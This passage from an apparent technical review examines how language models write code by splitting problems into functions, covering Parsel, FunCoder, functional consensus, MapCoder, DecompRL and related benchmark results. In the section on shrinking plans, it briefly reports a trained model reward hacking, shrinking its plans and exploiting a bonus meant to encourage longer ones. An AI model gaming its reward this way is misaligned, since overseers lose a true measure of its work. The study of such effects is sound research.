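Weak tests are a bigger danger with recombination because it produces so many wrong programs. For the model that gets each function right 20% of the time, about seven of the 4,096 combinations are correct on average. If the tests wrongly accept 1% of the incorrect programs, about 41 of those pass too, so a randomly chosen passing program will usually be wrong. With eight whole programs, most likely none would pass, and the user would at least know that the attempt had failed. Weak tests therefore do the most damage on hard problems, where recombination could also help most. This calculation treats wrong programs as independent, but many real ones share the same faulty function, so tests that miss that fault may accept hundreds of them.

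The same problem limits repeated sampling of whole programs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if tests sometimes accept wrong programs, accuracy has a ceiling that more sampling cannot raise. When they also counted the harm from wrong programs that pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Tests can also reject correct programs, as Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys*.

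### Chains of string operations

An experiment with Codex nearly matches the conditions of the worked example. Chen and colleagues wrote 13 building blocks, each with a short instruction for changing a piece of text (a string), such as "convert the string s to lowercase" or "reverse the order of words in the string", and one line of Python that carries it out. They chained several instructions into one docstring and asked Codex for the whole program. Each extra instruction cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. They remarked that a human programmer who can chain two such steps should be able to chain any number.

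Zelikman and colleagues repeated the experiment, giving Parsel each instruction as the description of a separate function. On the longer chains, Parsel solved more problems by swapping parts between two programs than Codex did with 16 whole programs.

A simple calculation gives roughly this result. If each operation is right with probability $p$, sampling two versions of each of $n$ operations yields a correct program with probability $(1-(1-p)^2)^n$, and sampling 16 whole programs yields one with probability $1-(1-p^n)^{16}$. Codex's decline suggests a $p$ between a third and a half. In that range, sampling two versions of each operation becomes the better method at six or seven operations. Its relative advantage can be large even when both methods fail most of the time. At $p$ = 0.4 and ten operations, the formulas give success rates of 1.2% for recombined parts and 0.17% for whole programs.

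Recombination may not explain all of Parsel's advantage, because each request also described only one operation. Codex made more mistakes when a description involved many operations and variables. In one example, the docstring described a function that adds 3 to `y`, subtracts 4 from both `x` and `w`, and returns the product of all four numbers. Codex's code left `w` unchanged and returned `z * w`. Codex made these errors even though its prompt described the whole task, and shorter requests could have made each part more reliable even without recombination.

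The experiment also uses programs that are easier to split than most real ones. The list of instructions is already a plan, so the model doesn't have to invent one. Every function takes one string and returns one string, which makes $q$ close to 1.

Even here, some descriptions could produce shared errors. The code for "remove every third character from the string" removes the first character, the fourth and so on, because Python counts from 0. It turns "abcdef" into "bcef", whereas most programmers would probably write code that returns "abde". If this code set the expected answers, a model could follow the instruction sensibly every time and still fail. Longer chains are more likely to include such an instruction, so part of Codex's decline may come from the wording of the task.

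### Do newer models still fail on chains?

In the most similar tests of newer models, accuracy still falls as the number of steps grows, but these tests involve running, checking or repairing code rather than writing it from a list of instructions.

*Debugging code world models* (2026) tested Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, on predicting the output of nested string functions. The model was right about 95% of the time with one function, 75% with two and 25% with five. If errors were independent, the last two figures would be about 91% and 79%. With other types of data, the model was right every time at a depth of five, so nesting was not the main difficulty, and the string results may not carry over to other programs. Writing a string operation is also easier in one respect than predicting its output, because the model doesn't have to work out the string after each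 step.

Splitting a task can help with nested function calls even when the model gets only one try at each part. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), models evaluated chains of small functions, each adding 1, 2 or 3 to the result of the one before. Eight small open models answered 1–15% of eight-step chains correctly in a single model call, and 43–99% with a separate model call for each step. Listing the steps within a single model call made little difference, which suggests the gain came from the separate calls rather than from having a plan.

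The strongest models fail in a different way, sometimes solving problems separately but not in combination. In *CodeWalk*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) combined existing coding problems into larger ones, including sets of bugs whose fixes touched the same files. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol fixed every bug when given one at a time, but solved only 86.5% of the tasks with two bugs and 78.6% of those with three. In another test, it had to complete computer-checked proofs that chains of functions behaved correctly. It succeeded on 94% of single functions but 35% of chains of three, compared with the 83% expected if errors were independent. It completed no chains of ten. The checking software accepted 19 of its attempts at that length, but a stricter final check rejected all 19 because they left out required parts of the specification.

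The decline in bug fixing may partly reflect how hard the bugs were to find, since the model got one list of failing tests and no description of each bug. But Fang and colleagues also point to interference, where fixing one bug disturbs the code around another. In the terms of the worked example, GPT-5.6-Sol already had a $p$ of 1 for single repairs, so writing eight versions of each repair in isolation would add little if the failures come from how the repairs interact.

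## Is it better to choose the parts while coding?

Chen, Tang and colleagues object to plans like Parsel's because the planner chooses the parts before coding reveals the difficulties, and can't revise the top-level design afterwards. Their 2024 system, FunCoder, lets the model define new helper functions while it writes the code that calls them.

One of their examples is a contest problem about presents. You must give two friends specified quantities of whole numbers, with no number used twice. The first friend won't accept multiples of a prime x, and the second won't accept multiples of a prime y. The program must find the smallest v for which the numbers 1 to v are enough. In a single pass, GPT-3.5 sensibly used binary search to find v, but it counted the multiples of x as the numbers the first friend would accept. It printed 8 for a sample whose answer is 5.

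With FunCoder, the same model produced a correct program. In simplified form and with some names changed, the first step looks like this:

```python
def smallest_v(need1, need2, x, y):
    low, high = 1, 2_000_000_000
    while low < high:
        middle = (low + high) // 2
        if is_valid(middle, need1, need2, x, y):
            high = middle
        else:
            low = middle + 1
    return low

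def is_valid(v, need1, need2, x, y):
    """Return whether the numbers 1 to v are enough."""
    raise NotImplementedError()
```

The main function settles how to search and leaves open how to check a value of v. That check has three conditions: enough numbers that x doesn't divide, enough that y doesn't divide, and enough in total after leaving out those that both divide. For the third condition the model wanted the least common multiple of x and y, so it added another helper, `gcd`, which finds the greatest common divisor. Someone planning in advance would have had to work out the third condition before seeing any use for `gcd`. (The program didn't really need it, because the least common multiple of two different primes is simply their product.)

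### Writing each parent twice

A placeholder like `is_valid` above, which has a signature and a description but no working code, is called a stub. FunCoder gives each stub to the model as the next function to write, and the model may leave stubs for new helper functions. FunCoder finishes one branch before starting another and goes at most six levels deep. A branch ends when the model writes a function without adding helpers. New helpers may not call existing functions, so functions can't call each other in a circle as they can in Parsel, which has to search such functions as a group.

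At this point the parents are only drafts, because the model wrote them before the helpers they call existed. FunCoder's prompt includes a demonstration program that adds up the prime factors two numbers have in common. One helper's description, "get a list of prime factors", could mean [2, 3] or [2, 2, 3] for 12. If the helper repeats factors, 12 and 8 have [2, 2] in common, and the draft parent returns 4 instead of the correct 2.

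FunCoder therefore works back up from the functions that call no others. Once the helpers of a parent function are finished, the model rewrites the parent after seeing their code. In this example, it could remove the repeated factors before adding. In Parsel, the model writes the parent using only the descriptions of its helpers.

The drawback is that FunCoder can't recombine parts freely, because it settles on one version of each helper before rewriting the parent. It still uses a modest number of tokens. Chen, Tang and colleagues calculate that producing a program of N tokens takes at most (k + 5)N tokens, with k versions of each function.

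### Functional consensus

FunCoder also has to choose among the versions of each helper without tests for it. It does this by functional consensus, which means running all the versions on the same inputs and keeping the one whose outputs agree most with those of the others. If $F$ is the set of versions and $X$ a set of inputs that the model has made up, the similarity of two versions is the share of inputs on which they give the same output:

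$$\text{sim}(f,g)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb{1}[f(x)=g(x)].$$

The system keeps the version with the highest total similarity to the rest:

$$f^*=\underset{f\in F}{\arg\max}\sum_{g\in F,\;g\neq f}\text{sim}(f,g).$$

Chen, Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should return every square root of a number, including imaginary ones. Suppose there are ten candidates and two inputs, 4 and −9:

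| Number of candidates | Output for 4 | Output for −9 | Agreements per candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2, −2 | Crash | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3i, −3i | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 2 | 2, −2 | 3i, −3i | 6 + 4 = 10 |

The two correct candidates score highest, although they are the smallest group, because each of the other groups matches their output on one input. AlphaCode's method of grouping programs with identical outputs would have chosen one of the five that crash. FunCoder also deducts 100 points for a crash and uses any examples in the problem statement to discard wrong candidates for the main function.

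Models can write their own tests as an alternative, but these tests are often wrong. Chen, Tang and colleagues had two models write seven tests for each HumanEval problem and checked the tests against a correct human solution. When a program failed, the tests were often wrong. Programs that passed could also be wrong, as were about 30% of those by StableCode, a small model with 3 billion parameters. Newer small models still write wrong tests. In *PaT*, Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 4B write about seven tests per HumanEval problem, and at least one test was wrong for 37% of the problems.

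### When the majority is wrong

Functional consensus works in the square-root example because the wrong candidates don't agree on both inputs. Suppose the five candidates that crashed had ignored the minus sign and returned 3 and −3 for −9. They would agree on both inputs and score 10, the same as the correct candidates. With a sixth candidate of the same kind, the wrong answer would win by 12 to 11. More negative inputs would widen the gap.

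FunCoder's own demonstration program contains a mistake that several candidates could easily share. Its `prime_factor` function checks for factors only up to just past the square root of the number, so it misses larger ones. For 10 it returns only [2], and the program then gives the sum of the common prime factors of 10 and 15 as 0 instead of 5. The error is a natural one because stopping near the square root is correct when checking whether a number is prime.

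How often this happens depends on how hard the problems are. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared programs by four models on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. All four programs behaved identically on 147 of the 164 problems, and on about seven of those, all four were wrong. In *Semantic Voting* (2026), which used basic Python problems, voting overlooked a correct program on only 1.5–2.7% of problems on average. These errors tended to recur on the same problems. It was more common for no candidate to be correct.

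The loss is larger on contest problems. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) drew 64 whole programs per LiveCodeBench problem from Qwen3 4B. At least one program was correct for 48.9% of the problems, but choosing by functional consensus solved 41.2%. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes a contest problem where picking the most common program fails because the model's samples share a mistake, which is not moving on to the next letter of a string.

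### How much of the gain came from splitting?

Chen, Tang and colleagues added FunCoder's components one at a time, testing on HumanEval with a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The token counts include prompts.

| Method | Solved | Tokens per problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single pass | 68.3% | 887 |
| Splitting, parents not rewritten | 72.6% | 1,234 |
| Splitting, parents rewritten | 78.7% | 3,343 |
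| The same, 11 versions, largest identical group | 75.0% | 5,071 |
| The same, 11 versions, generated tests | 80.5% | 5,408 |
| The same, 11 versions, functional consensus | 85.4% | 5,402 |
| CodeT: 11 whole programs, generated tests | 81.1% | 4,479 |

Splitting and rewriting raised the score by ten points, even before the system chose among several versions. That is surprising given the format tax, but FunCoder avoids part of the tax by letting the model see each parent function's helpers when it rewrites the parent. Rewriting also gives the model a second attempt at each parent. The single-pass baseline had no chance to revise its program, so some of the six points from rewriting may simply come from the extra attempt.

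CodeT is a better comparison because it also has 11 samples and a way to choose among them. It reached 81.1% without splitting anything, a gain of 12.8 points compared with FunCoder's 17.1. When FunCoder also used generated tests, it scored 80.5%, slightly less than CodeT, and used more tokens. On these short problems, splitting did not improve the score when both methods chose by generated tests.

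FunCoder's lead of four points, or seven problems, appeared only with functional consensus. Chen, Tang and colleagues didn't report the comparison needed here, which is functional consensus over 11 whole programs. The later work by Launer and colleagues shows that consensus can help a great deal without splitting the program into parts, since it raised Qwen3 4B from 30.8% on a single attempt to the 41.2% mentioned above. Their method got some help from running the programs on the benchmark's own test inputs, though without the expected outputs.

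HumanEval problems rarely need many parts, so splitting has a better chance to show its worth on xCodeEval, a set of contest problems. Chen, Tang and colleagues used 500 of them:

| Model | Single pass | CodeT | FunCoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 20.2% | 23.2% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 37.4% | 44.0% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 35.4% | 39.6% | 39.8% |

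With GPT-3.5, FunCoder beat CodeT by eight points but used 2.7 times as many tokens. With GPT-4, CodeT alone achieved 6.6 points of FunCoder's 11.2-point gain. On the 118 hardest problems, which the benchmark labels "expert", FunCoder and CodeT each solved four (3.4%), while GPT-4 alone solved two (1.7%). With GPT-4o mini, FunCoder solved only one more problem than CodeT out of 500. GPT-4o mini's single-pass score was slightly below GPT-4's, so greater ability doesn't explain the small lead.

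### Reusing parts and replacing plans

Two other systems use what the model learns from a first attempt, but still write each final program in one output.

*CodeChain* (Le, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has the model write 20 programs per problem, each made of separate functions. It takes the functions from programs that pass the visible tests, groups similar ones, and picks the most typical function in each group. It then prompts the model with these functions for 20 new programs that reuse or adapt them, and repeats the process for up to five rounds. Because the model writes each new program with the reused functions in its prompt, it has a chance to fix mismatches that recombination would leave in place.

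CodeChain raised GPT-3.5's score on APPS from 22.3% to 30.2%, but the baseline had no access to tests. When both used CodeT's method to choose among programs, GPT-3.5 scored 32.5% alone and 35.3% with CodeChain, so the gain shrank from eight points to three. An experiment with a single round of revision on a separate set of problems gives better evidence for the value of the parts themselves. The model scored 30.2% when shown whole programs that had passed the visible tests, and 35.1% when shown typical functions from such programs. Without revision, asking for separate functions lowered the score from 26.0% to 22.4%.

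MapCoder (Islam, Ali and Parvez, 2024) writes each program as a whole instead of splitting it into separately written functions. The model recalls a few similar problems, outlines a full solution based on each, and rates its confidence in each outline. It turns the highest-rated outline into a program and tries to fix the program if it fails the sample tests. If several repairs don't work, it moves on to the next outline. This addresses the objection to fixed plans more crudely than FunCoder does, by discarding a plan that fails.

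With GPT-4, MapCoder raised the score on CodeContests from 12.1% to 28.5%. It took 19 model calls and about 38,700 tokens per problem, compared with 1,100 tokens for a single pass. Five single-pass attempts solved 18.8% when the best was chosen using the hidden tests. MapCoder did better than that, but the tokens it used would have been enough for about 35 attempts. Debugging mattered most, since removing it cut the score on HumanEval with GPT-3.5 from 80% to 66%, while removing the outlines cut it to 70%.

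### Do later models still benefit?

Smaller models benefit from choosing the parts while coding, though on hard problems most of the benefit comes from extra samples. Yoon and colleagues reran FunCoder on xCodeEval in 2026. Qwen3 32B, a 2025 model, solved 30.8% of the problems in a single pass, 39.8% with the best of five whole programs, and 42.4% with FunCoder. FunCoder cost about 2.4 times as much as the five programs. Across the six models tested, it scored between 0.2 points lower and 3.2 points higher than the best of five.

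Yoon and colleagues extended the objection to early planning to FunCoder, which tells the model that it can split a function if it is too hard. The model therefore has to judge the difficulty before trying. Their system, PaT, first samples several whole programs and splits the problem only if none passes the generated tests. With Qwen3 32B, it solved 43.0% of the problems and cost about a quarter less than FunCoder. With Qwen3 4B, it cost more than FunCoder because more first attempts failed, but it raised the score from 29.0% to 34.2%. A failed attempt seems to be a better guide to when splitting is worthwhile than the model's estimate of difficulty.

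MapCoder can still help very small models. In *Adaptive Confidence Gating in Multi-Agent Collaboration for Efficient and Optimized Code Generation* (2026), it raised Pangu-1B's average score on four sets of short problems from 39.5% to 56.0%.

None of these tests ran FunCoder on a 2026 frontier model. *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (2024) reported that prompting methods designed for earlier models could help more advanced models less, or even make their results worse. One likely reason is that a model that reasons before answering can try an approach and abandon it before writing any code, which gives it some of the flexibility that FunCoder was built to provide, but in a single pass.

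The closest recent evidence comes from a test of planning without splitting the program into parts. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), models with their reasoning mode switched off wrote a short list of steps and then a whole program that followed it. On 175 LiveCodeBench problems, planning first raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 65.7% to 66.9%, a gain of two problems, but lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 65.1% to 56.6%. That drop fits the worry that a plan made too early can commit a model to a poor approach. However, the same DeepSeek model reached 73.0% when it followed steps written by GPT-5.6-Sol, so planning first was not harmful in itself, and the result depended heavily on which model wrote the plan.

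## Can a model be trained to split problems well?

The systems described so far took their plans from models that had not been trained to write them. In July 2026, Decugis and colleagues, based mainly at Meta, introduced DecompRL, a method that trains models both to write Parsel-style plans and to fill in the functions. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

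### How DecompRL trains its two models

DecompRL starts with two copies of one model. The first writes plans, and the second writes the functions, one per request. The planning prompt requires each function's docstring to describe its behaviour fully and any shared state to be passed as an argument.

For each contest problem, the first copy writes eight plans of up to six functions, and the second writes eight versions of every function. A six-function plan takes 48 short generations, which can be combined into 8⁶ = 262,144 programs. DecompRL picks 512 combinations at random and runs them. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

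The copy that writes plans trains for 30,000 steps while the copy that writes functions stays fixed, and then they swap. If both trained at once, each would be adapting to a model that kept changing. When the researchers tried this with Code World Model, its outputs lost their variety, which recombination needs to work.

### Which part deserves the credit?

Rewards go to whole programs, but training has to adjust the probability of each plan and each function. Suppose a plan has four functions, with several versions of each, and every version has a 50% chance of being correct. If the system joined the first versions into one program, the second versions into another, and so on, each version would appear in only one program. A correct version would then end up in a failing program seven times out of eight, because at least one of the other three functions would be wrong, and training would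 usually treat good code as bad.

With 512 random combinations, each version appears in about 64 programs, with different partners. On average, about eight of those programs pass if the version is correct, and none pass if it is wrong. A version's average reward therefore depends much more on the version itself than on the luck of a single pairing.

Decugis and colleagues prove that averaging over all combinations never increases the variance, which is how much the estimate would change if the model wrote everything again. For two functions with $k$ versions each, the variance of the average reward is

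$$\frac{V_A+V_B}{k}+\frac{V_{AB}}{k^2} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{V_A+V_B+V_{AB}}{k}.$$

Here $V_A$ and $V_B$ measure the variation due to each function alone, and $V_{AB}$ measures the variation due to particular pairings. Recombination shrinks only the last term. In the four-function example with eight versions of each, this cuts the variance by about two thirds.

The researchers also had to decide what a set of rewards is worth. A plain average favours problems that the model can already solve fairly often, while a maximum only registers whether anything worked. They used a function called logmeanexp, which lies between the two:

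$$\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j/\beta}\right).$$

The $r_j$ are the rewards of $N$ programs. A large $\beta$ gives nearly the average, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives nearly the maximum. With $\beta$ = 0.07, the setting used for Qwen 2.5 7B, one passing program among 512 raises the value from 0 to 0.56, whereas going from half the programs passing to all of them adds only 0.05. A plain average would rise by 0.002 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The training therefore mainly rewards getting at least one program to pass.

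To calculate a plan's credit, DecompRL takes the logmeanexp over the programs from all eight plans and subtracts a leave-one-out baseline, which is the same calculation without that plan's programs. For a version of a function, it leaves out the programs that use that version. If two plans both solve a problem, logmeanexp gives each some credit, whereas a plain maximum would give neither any because removing one plan would leave the maximum unchanged. When the researchers dropped the leave-one-out baseline, rewards were much lower and stopped rising sooner.

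### Results by token budget

Decugis and colleagues compared DecompRL with several ways of training Qwen 2.5 7B to write whole programs. These are the shares of 279 LiveCodeBench problems solved:

| Tokens per problem | Whole programs, untrained | Whole programs, GRPO | Whole programs, best method | DecompRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 21% | 32% | 32% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 30% | 38% | 39% | 40% |
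| 100,000 | 33% | 40% | 41% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 39% | 44% | 46% | 48% |

Among whole-program methods, GRPO was best at 10,000 tokens, and a method that trains the model to succeed at least once in eight attempts was best at 50,000 and 100,000. At 500,000, that method tied with one that applied logmeanexp to whole programs. Both used a different training objective from GRPO and, without splitting problems, beat it by half as much as DecompRL did.

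DecompRL overtakes the best whole-program method somewhere between 10,000 and 50,000 tokens. Above that, it leads by one to three points, or about three to eight problems. Like Parsel, it also had far more chances to pass the hidden tests. With 500,000 tokens, it could write about 125 plans and try up to 512,000 combinations, while GRPO could write about 900 whole programs.

### How large is the format tax?

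Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 11.0% of LiveCodeBench problems when it split them into parts and 14.0% when it wrote whole programs. After DecompRL training, it solved 18.0% by splitting them.

Decugis and colleagues label these as single-attempt scores, but they compare the methods at about 4,000 tokens each, enough for one plan with all its combinations or about ten whole programs. The 14.0% can't be the score for one whole program, since the same model solved only 6% of the problems with 1,000 tokens. The three-point loss is therefore the part of the format tax that recombination didn't offset, and the figures don't show the loss when each method produces a single program.

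The 18.0% is also an improvement only over the untrained model. With 5,000 tokens, the GRPO-trained model solved 29% by writing whole programs. Training raised Code World Model's score on programs written in parts from 11.9% to 27.8%, but the researchers give no whole-program score for comparison.

The reported drop is larger for Llama 3.1 8B, from 26.6% to 14.5% on the 117 validation problems of CodeContests. This result also allows multiple attempts. Both methods had about 100,000 tokens, enough for 316 whole programs or ten plans with their functions. It is unclear whether Llama had already received the DecompRL training.

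Part of the performance lost by splitting problems probably comes from unfamiliarity. Only 65% of the solutions in the CodeContests training set contain functions, and developers train chat models heavily to answer with a complete program. Training can reduce this part of the loss. But on the easy LiveCodeBench problems, where recombination can help least, Qwen did worse writing in parts after training than it had writing whole programs before training.

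### Why do the plans shrink?

The plans contain fewer functions as training continues. Fewer functions mean fewer interfaces to get wrong, and a plan with one function has none, but then the model is writing whole programs again. Decugis and colleagues call this trend reward hacking, raising the score in a way the designers didn't intend. It could also be a sensible response to problems that don't need splitting, because the reward only measures whether programs pass.

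The shrinking of plans does matter at large budgets. Among Llama models that solved similar numbers of problems with ten plans each, those that wrote longer plans improved more when they had 100. The researchers tried adding a reward bonus for longer plans, but the model learned to exploit it. They also contradict themselves about $\beta$, recommending a lower value in one passage to delay the shrinking and reporting in another that a lower value speeds it up.

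A longer plan doesn't always really split the problem, though. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest number that is at least n and has only 1s in binary. The trained Qwen model wrote a plan with six functions for this short task. It described one as a placeholder, and the main function never calls another, which counts binary 1s. The plan also has the main function subtract 1 from the smallest power of two that is at least n, which gives 3 for n = 4, when the correct answer is 7. The system still found correct programs, possibly because every request for a function includes the full problem, so the model can put the whole solution into the main function and ignore the helpers.

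Models trained to split mathematics problems also tend to stop splitting them. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, had models list subproblems, solve them in order and then answer the original question. The models stopped listing useful subproblems when there was no minimum number, so the researchers required at least three.

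With that rule, training moved splitting from behind ordinary step-by-step reasoning to ahead of it. Qwen2.5-7B at first solved 0.4% of competition problems by splitting and 5.6% by ordinary reasoning. After training in each style, it solved 10.4% by splitting and 8.2% by ordinary reasoning. Liang and colleagues report a larger lead of 8.6 points for Qwen3-4B, but training in ordinary reasoning had lowered that model's score from 42.7% to 37.5%. In a longer run on harder problems, where training in ordinary reasoning did help, the lead was 1.4 points. These models also had their earlier answers available while solving later subproblems, so they avoided much of the difficulty of writing parts independently.

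### Does recombination save computing time?

Decugis and colleagues report that DecompRL cuts the number of generated tokens by a factor of about 50. Their timings for Qwen 2.5 7B, per problem and without parallel processing, show what that saves:

| Training method | Programs run | Tokens generated | Time to generate | Time to run programs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole programs, usual number | 16 | 10,000 | 108 s | 371 s | 479 s |
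| Whole programs, matched number | 512 | 198,000 | 2,100 s | 11,878 s | 14,000 s |
| DecompRL | 512 | 4,000 | 42 s | 11,878 s | 11,900 s |

The factor of 50 comes from comparing DecompRL with generating 512 whole programs per problem. In that comparison, total time falls by only 15%, because running the programs takes most of the time. Compared with generating the usual 16 programs, DecompRL generates 60% fewer tokens but takes about 25 times as long.

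DecompRL's speed advantage depends on the hardware. With eight graphics processors (GPUs) generating text and 128 threads running programs, it was 3.6 times as fast as generating and running 512 whole programs. Halving the number of threads reduced this to 2.3 times. With 72 GPUs and 128 threads, generation was no longer the bottleneck and the advantage shrank to 1.3 times. DecompRL therefore saves the most time when GPUs are scarce and ordinary processors are plentiful. Even then, 512 combinations of at most 48 functions are less varied than 512 programs written from scratch.

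Decugis and colleagues see DecompRL as a way to find solutions to problems that the model almost never solves. They don't propose it as a replacement for ordinary reinforcement learning, which they consider more efficient when the model is already strong. They suggest then training a single-pass model on the solutions DecompRL finds, but they haven't tested this second stage. This model would write whole programs, and splitting would only supply some of its training data.

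### What makes a plan good?

Most of DecompRL's improvement seems to come from better plans. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B and ten plans per problem, training only the plan writer worked about as well as training both copies. This supports the view of Zelikman and colleagues that planning is the bottleneck.

Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-Code*, found something similar without splitting the code. Their planner outlines an algorithm in prose, and a second model turns the outline into a whole program. They first train the planner on how well the resulting programs do, with the coder fixed, and then train the coder. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, these were the first-attempt scores on CodeContests:

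| What they trained | Solved |
| --- | --- |
| Neither planner nor coder | 22.6% |
| Coder only | 25.4% |
| Planner only | 26.7% |
| Both | 27.4% |
| One model with GRPO, no planner | 24.5% |

Training the planner alone gave most of the gain. Unlike DecompRL, the method also beat GRPO on a first attempt. This suggests that learning to plan needn't reduce accuracy by imposing a format, if one model still writes all the code in one pass. But the lead is only about three points, and the planner uses extra tokens.

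Both methods evaluate a plan by what the next model does with it. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) shows how training a planner to copy good plans instead can go wrong. Its tasks give example inputs and outputs, such as the input [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] and the output [14, 4]. The reference program for this example subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them. One model predicts the list that the next step should produce, and another writes the code for that step.

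The correct first list is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A model trained to copy reference steps predicted [7, 0, 2, 3, −1], which is right in three of five places. But no single operation in the small programming language can produce the predicted list, because the two 1s in the input would have to become different numbers. So a partly correct step can be useless to the model that has to carry it out.

Zenkner and colleagues therefore also rewarded the splitter for steps from which the code writer was likely to produce the right code. On one set of tasks, its steps matched the reference only 32% of the time, down from 79%, but the share of tasks solved rose from 66.5% to 73.6%. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, the system solved 69 of 200 tasks after extra training with this reward and 61 after the same amount of extra training without it.

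When the researchers gave the code writer the reference steps directly, it solved 94.7% of the tasks, far more than with either trained splitter. When they trained the splitter with only the new reward and no reference steps, performance fell below 20%. A splitter trained with this reward also needs retraining whenever the code writer changes. How much that matters for larger models is uncertain, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did much better with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans than with its own.

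### Can training reward individual functions?

DecompRL has to infer which functions are good from the programs they appear in. This works best if each version of a function is either right or wrong, regardless of which versions of the other functions it is combined with. For example, if two of four versions of function A and three of four versions of function B are right, exactly six of the 16 programs pass. In a table with A's versions as rows and B's as columns, the passes fill every cell where a correct row meets a correct column. This table has rank one, which means that multiplying a mark for each row by a mark for each column reproduces it completely. If a version of A worked with one correct version of B but not another, the table would no longer follow this pattern.

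Decugis and colleagues checked 20 plans that had each produced at least one passing program, and 17 followed the rule exactly. Across the 20 plans, 893 combinations should have passed under the rule, and 34 of them failed. So once a plan has produced a passing program, a version of one part that works in one combination usually works in others.

The check covers only successful plans, so a plan whose interfaces are so bad that no combination works never enters the sample. The plans were also small. The number of combinations implies that at least 15 of the 20 had three functions or fewer, and a plan with one function fits the pattern automatically. The result therefore provides little evidence about how often plans are sound, or about interfaces in larger programs.

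If each part is right or wrong by itself, it makes sense to check the parts directly. This is easiest in formal proofs, where a lemma's statement specifies exactly what other parts may assume and software can check each lemma's proof separately. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* (2025) reports that a model can be trained with reinforcement learning to split proofs into lemmas, and that this used samples more efficiently than writing whole proofs.

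Functions need tests instead. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite correct solutions, splitting each into several functions, and write tests for each function. The model being trained then filled in missing code. To label one of its functions, the researchers put it into the correct solution and ran that function's tests, so mistakes elsewhere couldn't affect the result. Training encouraged functions that passed and discouraged those that failed, and also used a label for the whole program.

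The labels identified real faults, since replacing the functions marked as bad with correct ones repaired 74.9% of failing programs that had both good and bad functions. Replacing the same number of functions at random repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions marked as good repaired 1.2%. Labels from another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, were much less reliable. They matched the tests on 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones, and training on them gave worse results.

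However, good labels led to only small gains. With Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, Nechnech and colleagues raised the LiveCodeBench score to 12.7%, compared with 11.6% for training on whole-program labels alone, and the HumanEval score didn't change. The method also doesn't teach a model to split problems, because the split comes from a known solution.

Training can target a faulty piece of code without dividing the program into functions. In *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026) run a failing program alongside a correct one and look for the first point where their behaviour meaningfully differs. They apply the training signal only to the code responsible. This method scored 82.1% on HumanEval, compared with 79.0% for ordinary GRPO, a difference of about five problems. It also made training 18% slower.

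Feedback on functions can also help choose among finished programs. In *FunPRM*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o4-mini for eight whole programs per problem, each organised into functions, and trained another model to score the programs function by function. Choosing the program with the best average score solved 80.9% of 131 LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 77.1% for a single attempt. When they dropped the request for functions and scored each program as a whole, they solved 80.1%, one problem fewer.

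## Is it the modular structure itself that helps?

When Zhang, Qin and colleagues asked o4-mini to write its code as functions, it solved only one more problem out of 131, so the larger gains in other systems may not come from the functions. Parsel, for example, changes four things at once. The model reasons about the solution before coding, the finished code consists of functions, the model writes those functions in separate requests, and tests pick the final program. Any of these could help on its own.

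Few experiments change only one of these factors: dividing code into functions, reasoning, test feedback, and writing the parts separately. Kang, Seo and Kim (2024), in *Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation*, come closest to isolating the effect of functions, because they compared the same code with and without them. Planning prompts isolate the effect of reasoning, since the model still writes a whole program. *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* isolates the combined effect of test feedback and the retries that depend on it. The effect of writing parts separately is harder to isolate, because the Parsel and FunCoder experiments that tested it also changed the number of candidates or attempts.

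### Do models learn more from code with functions?

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators*, tested whether tidier training examples make a model better at contest problems. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite working programs from APPS and CodeContests, first giving the variables descriptive names, then moving parts of the code into helper functions (typically three), and finally adding a summary of the functions at the top as a plan. The researchers used tests to reject rewrites that no longer worked.

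They then fine-tuned Code Llama 7B, a Meta model, on each set of programs, which means that they trained it further on those examples. The fine-tuned model always wrote its answers in a single pass. These are the shares of problems it solved:

| Training programs | APPS (introductory), 1 attempt | APPS (introductory), 25 attempts | CodeContests, 25 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 18.7% | 40.2% | 6.4% |
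| Renamed variables | 19.2% | 42.9% | 6.3% |
| Renamed variables and functions | 22.7% | 42.6% | 8.3% |
| Renamed variables, functions and plan | 22.1% | 43.8% | 7.0% |

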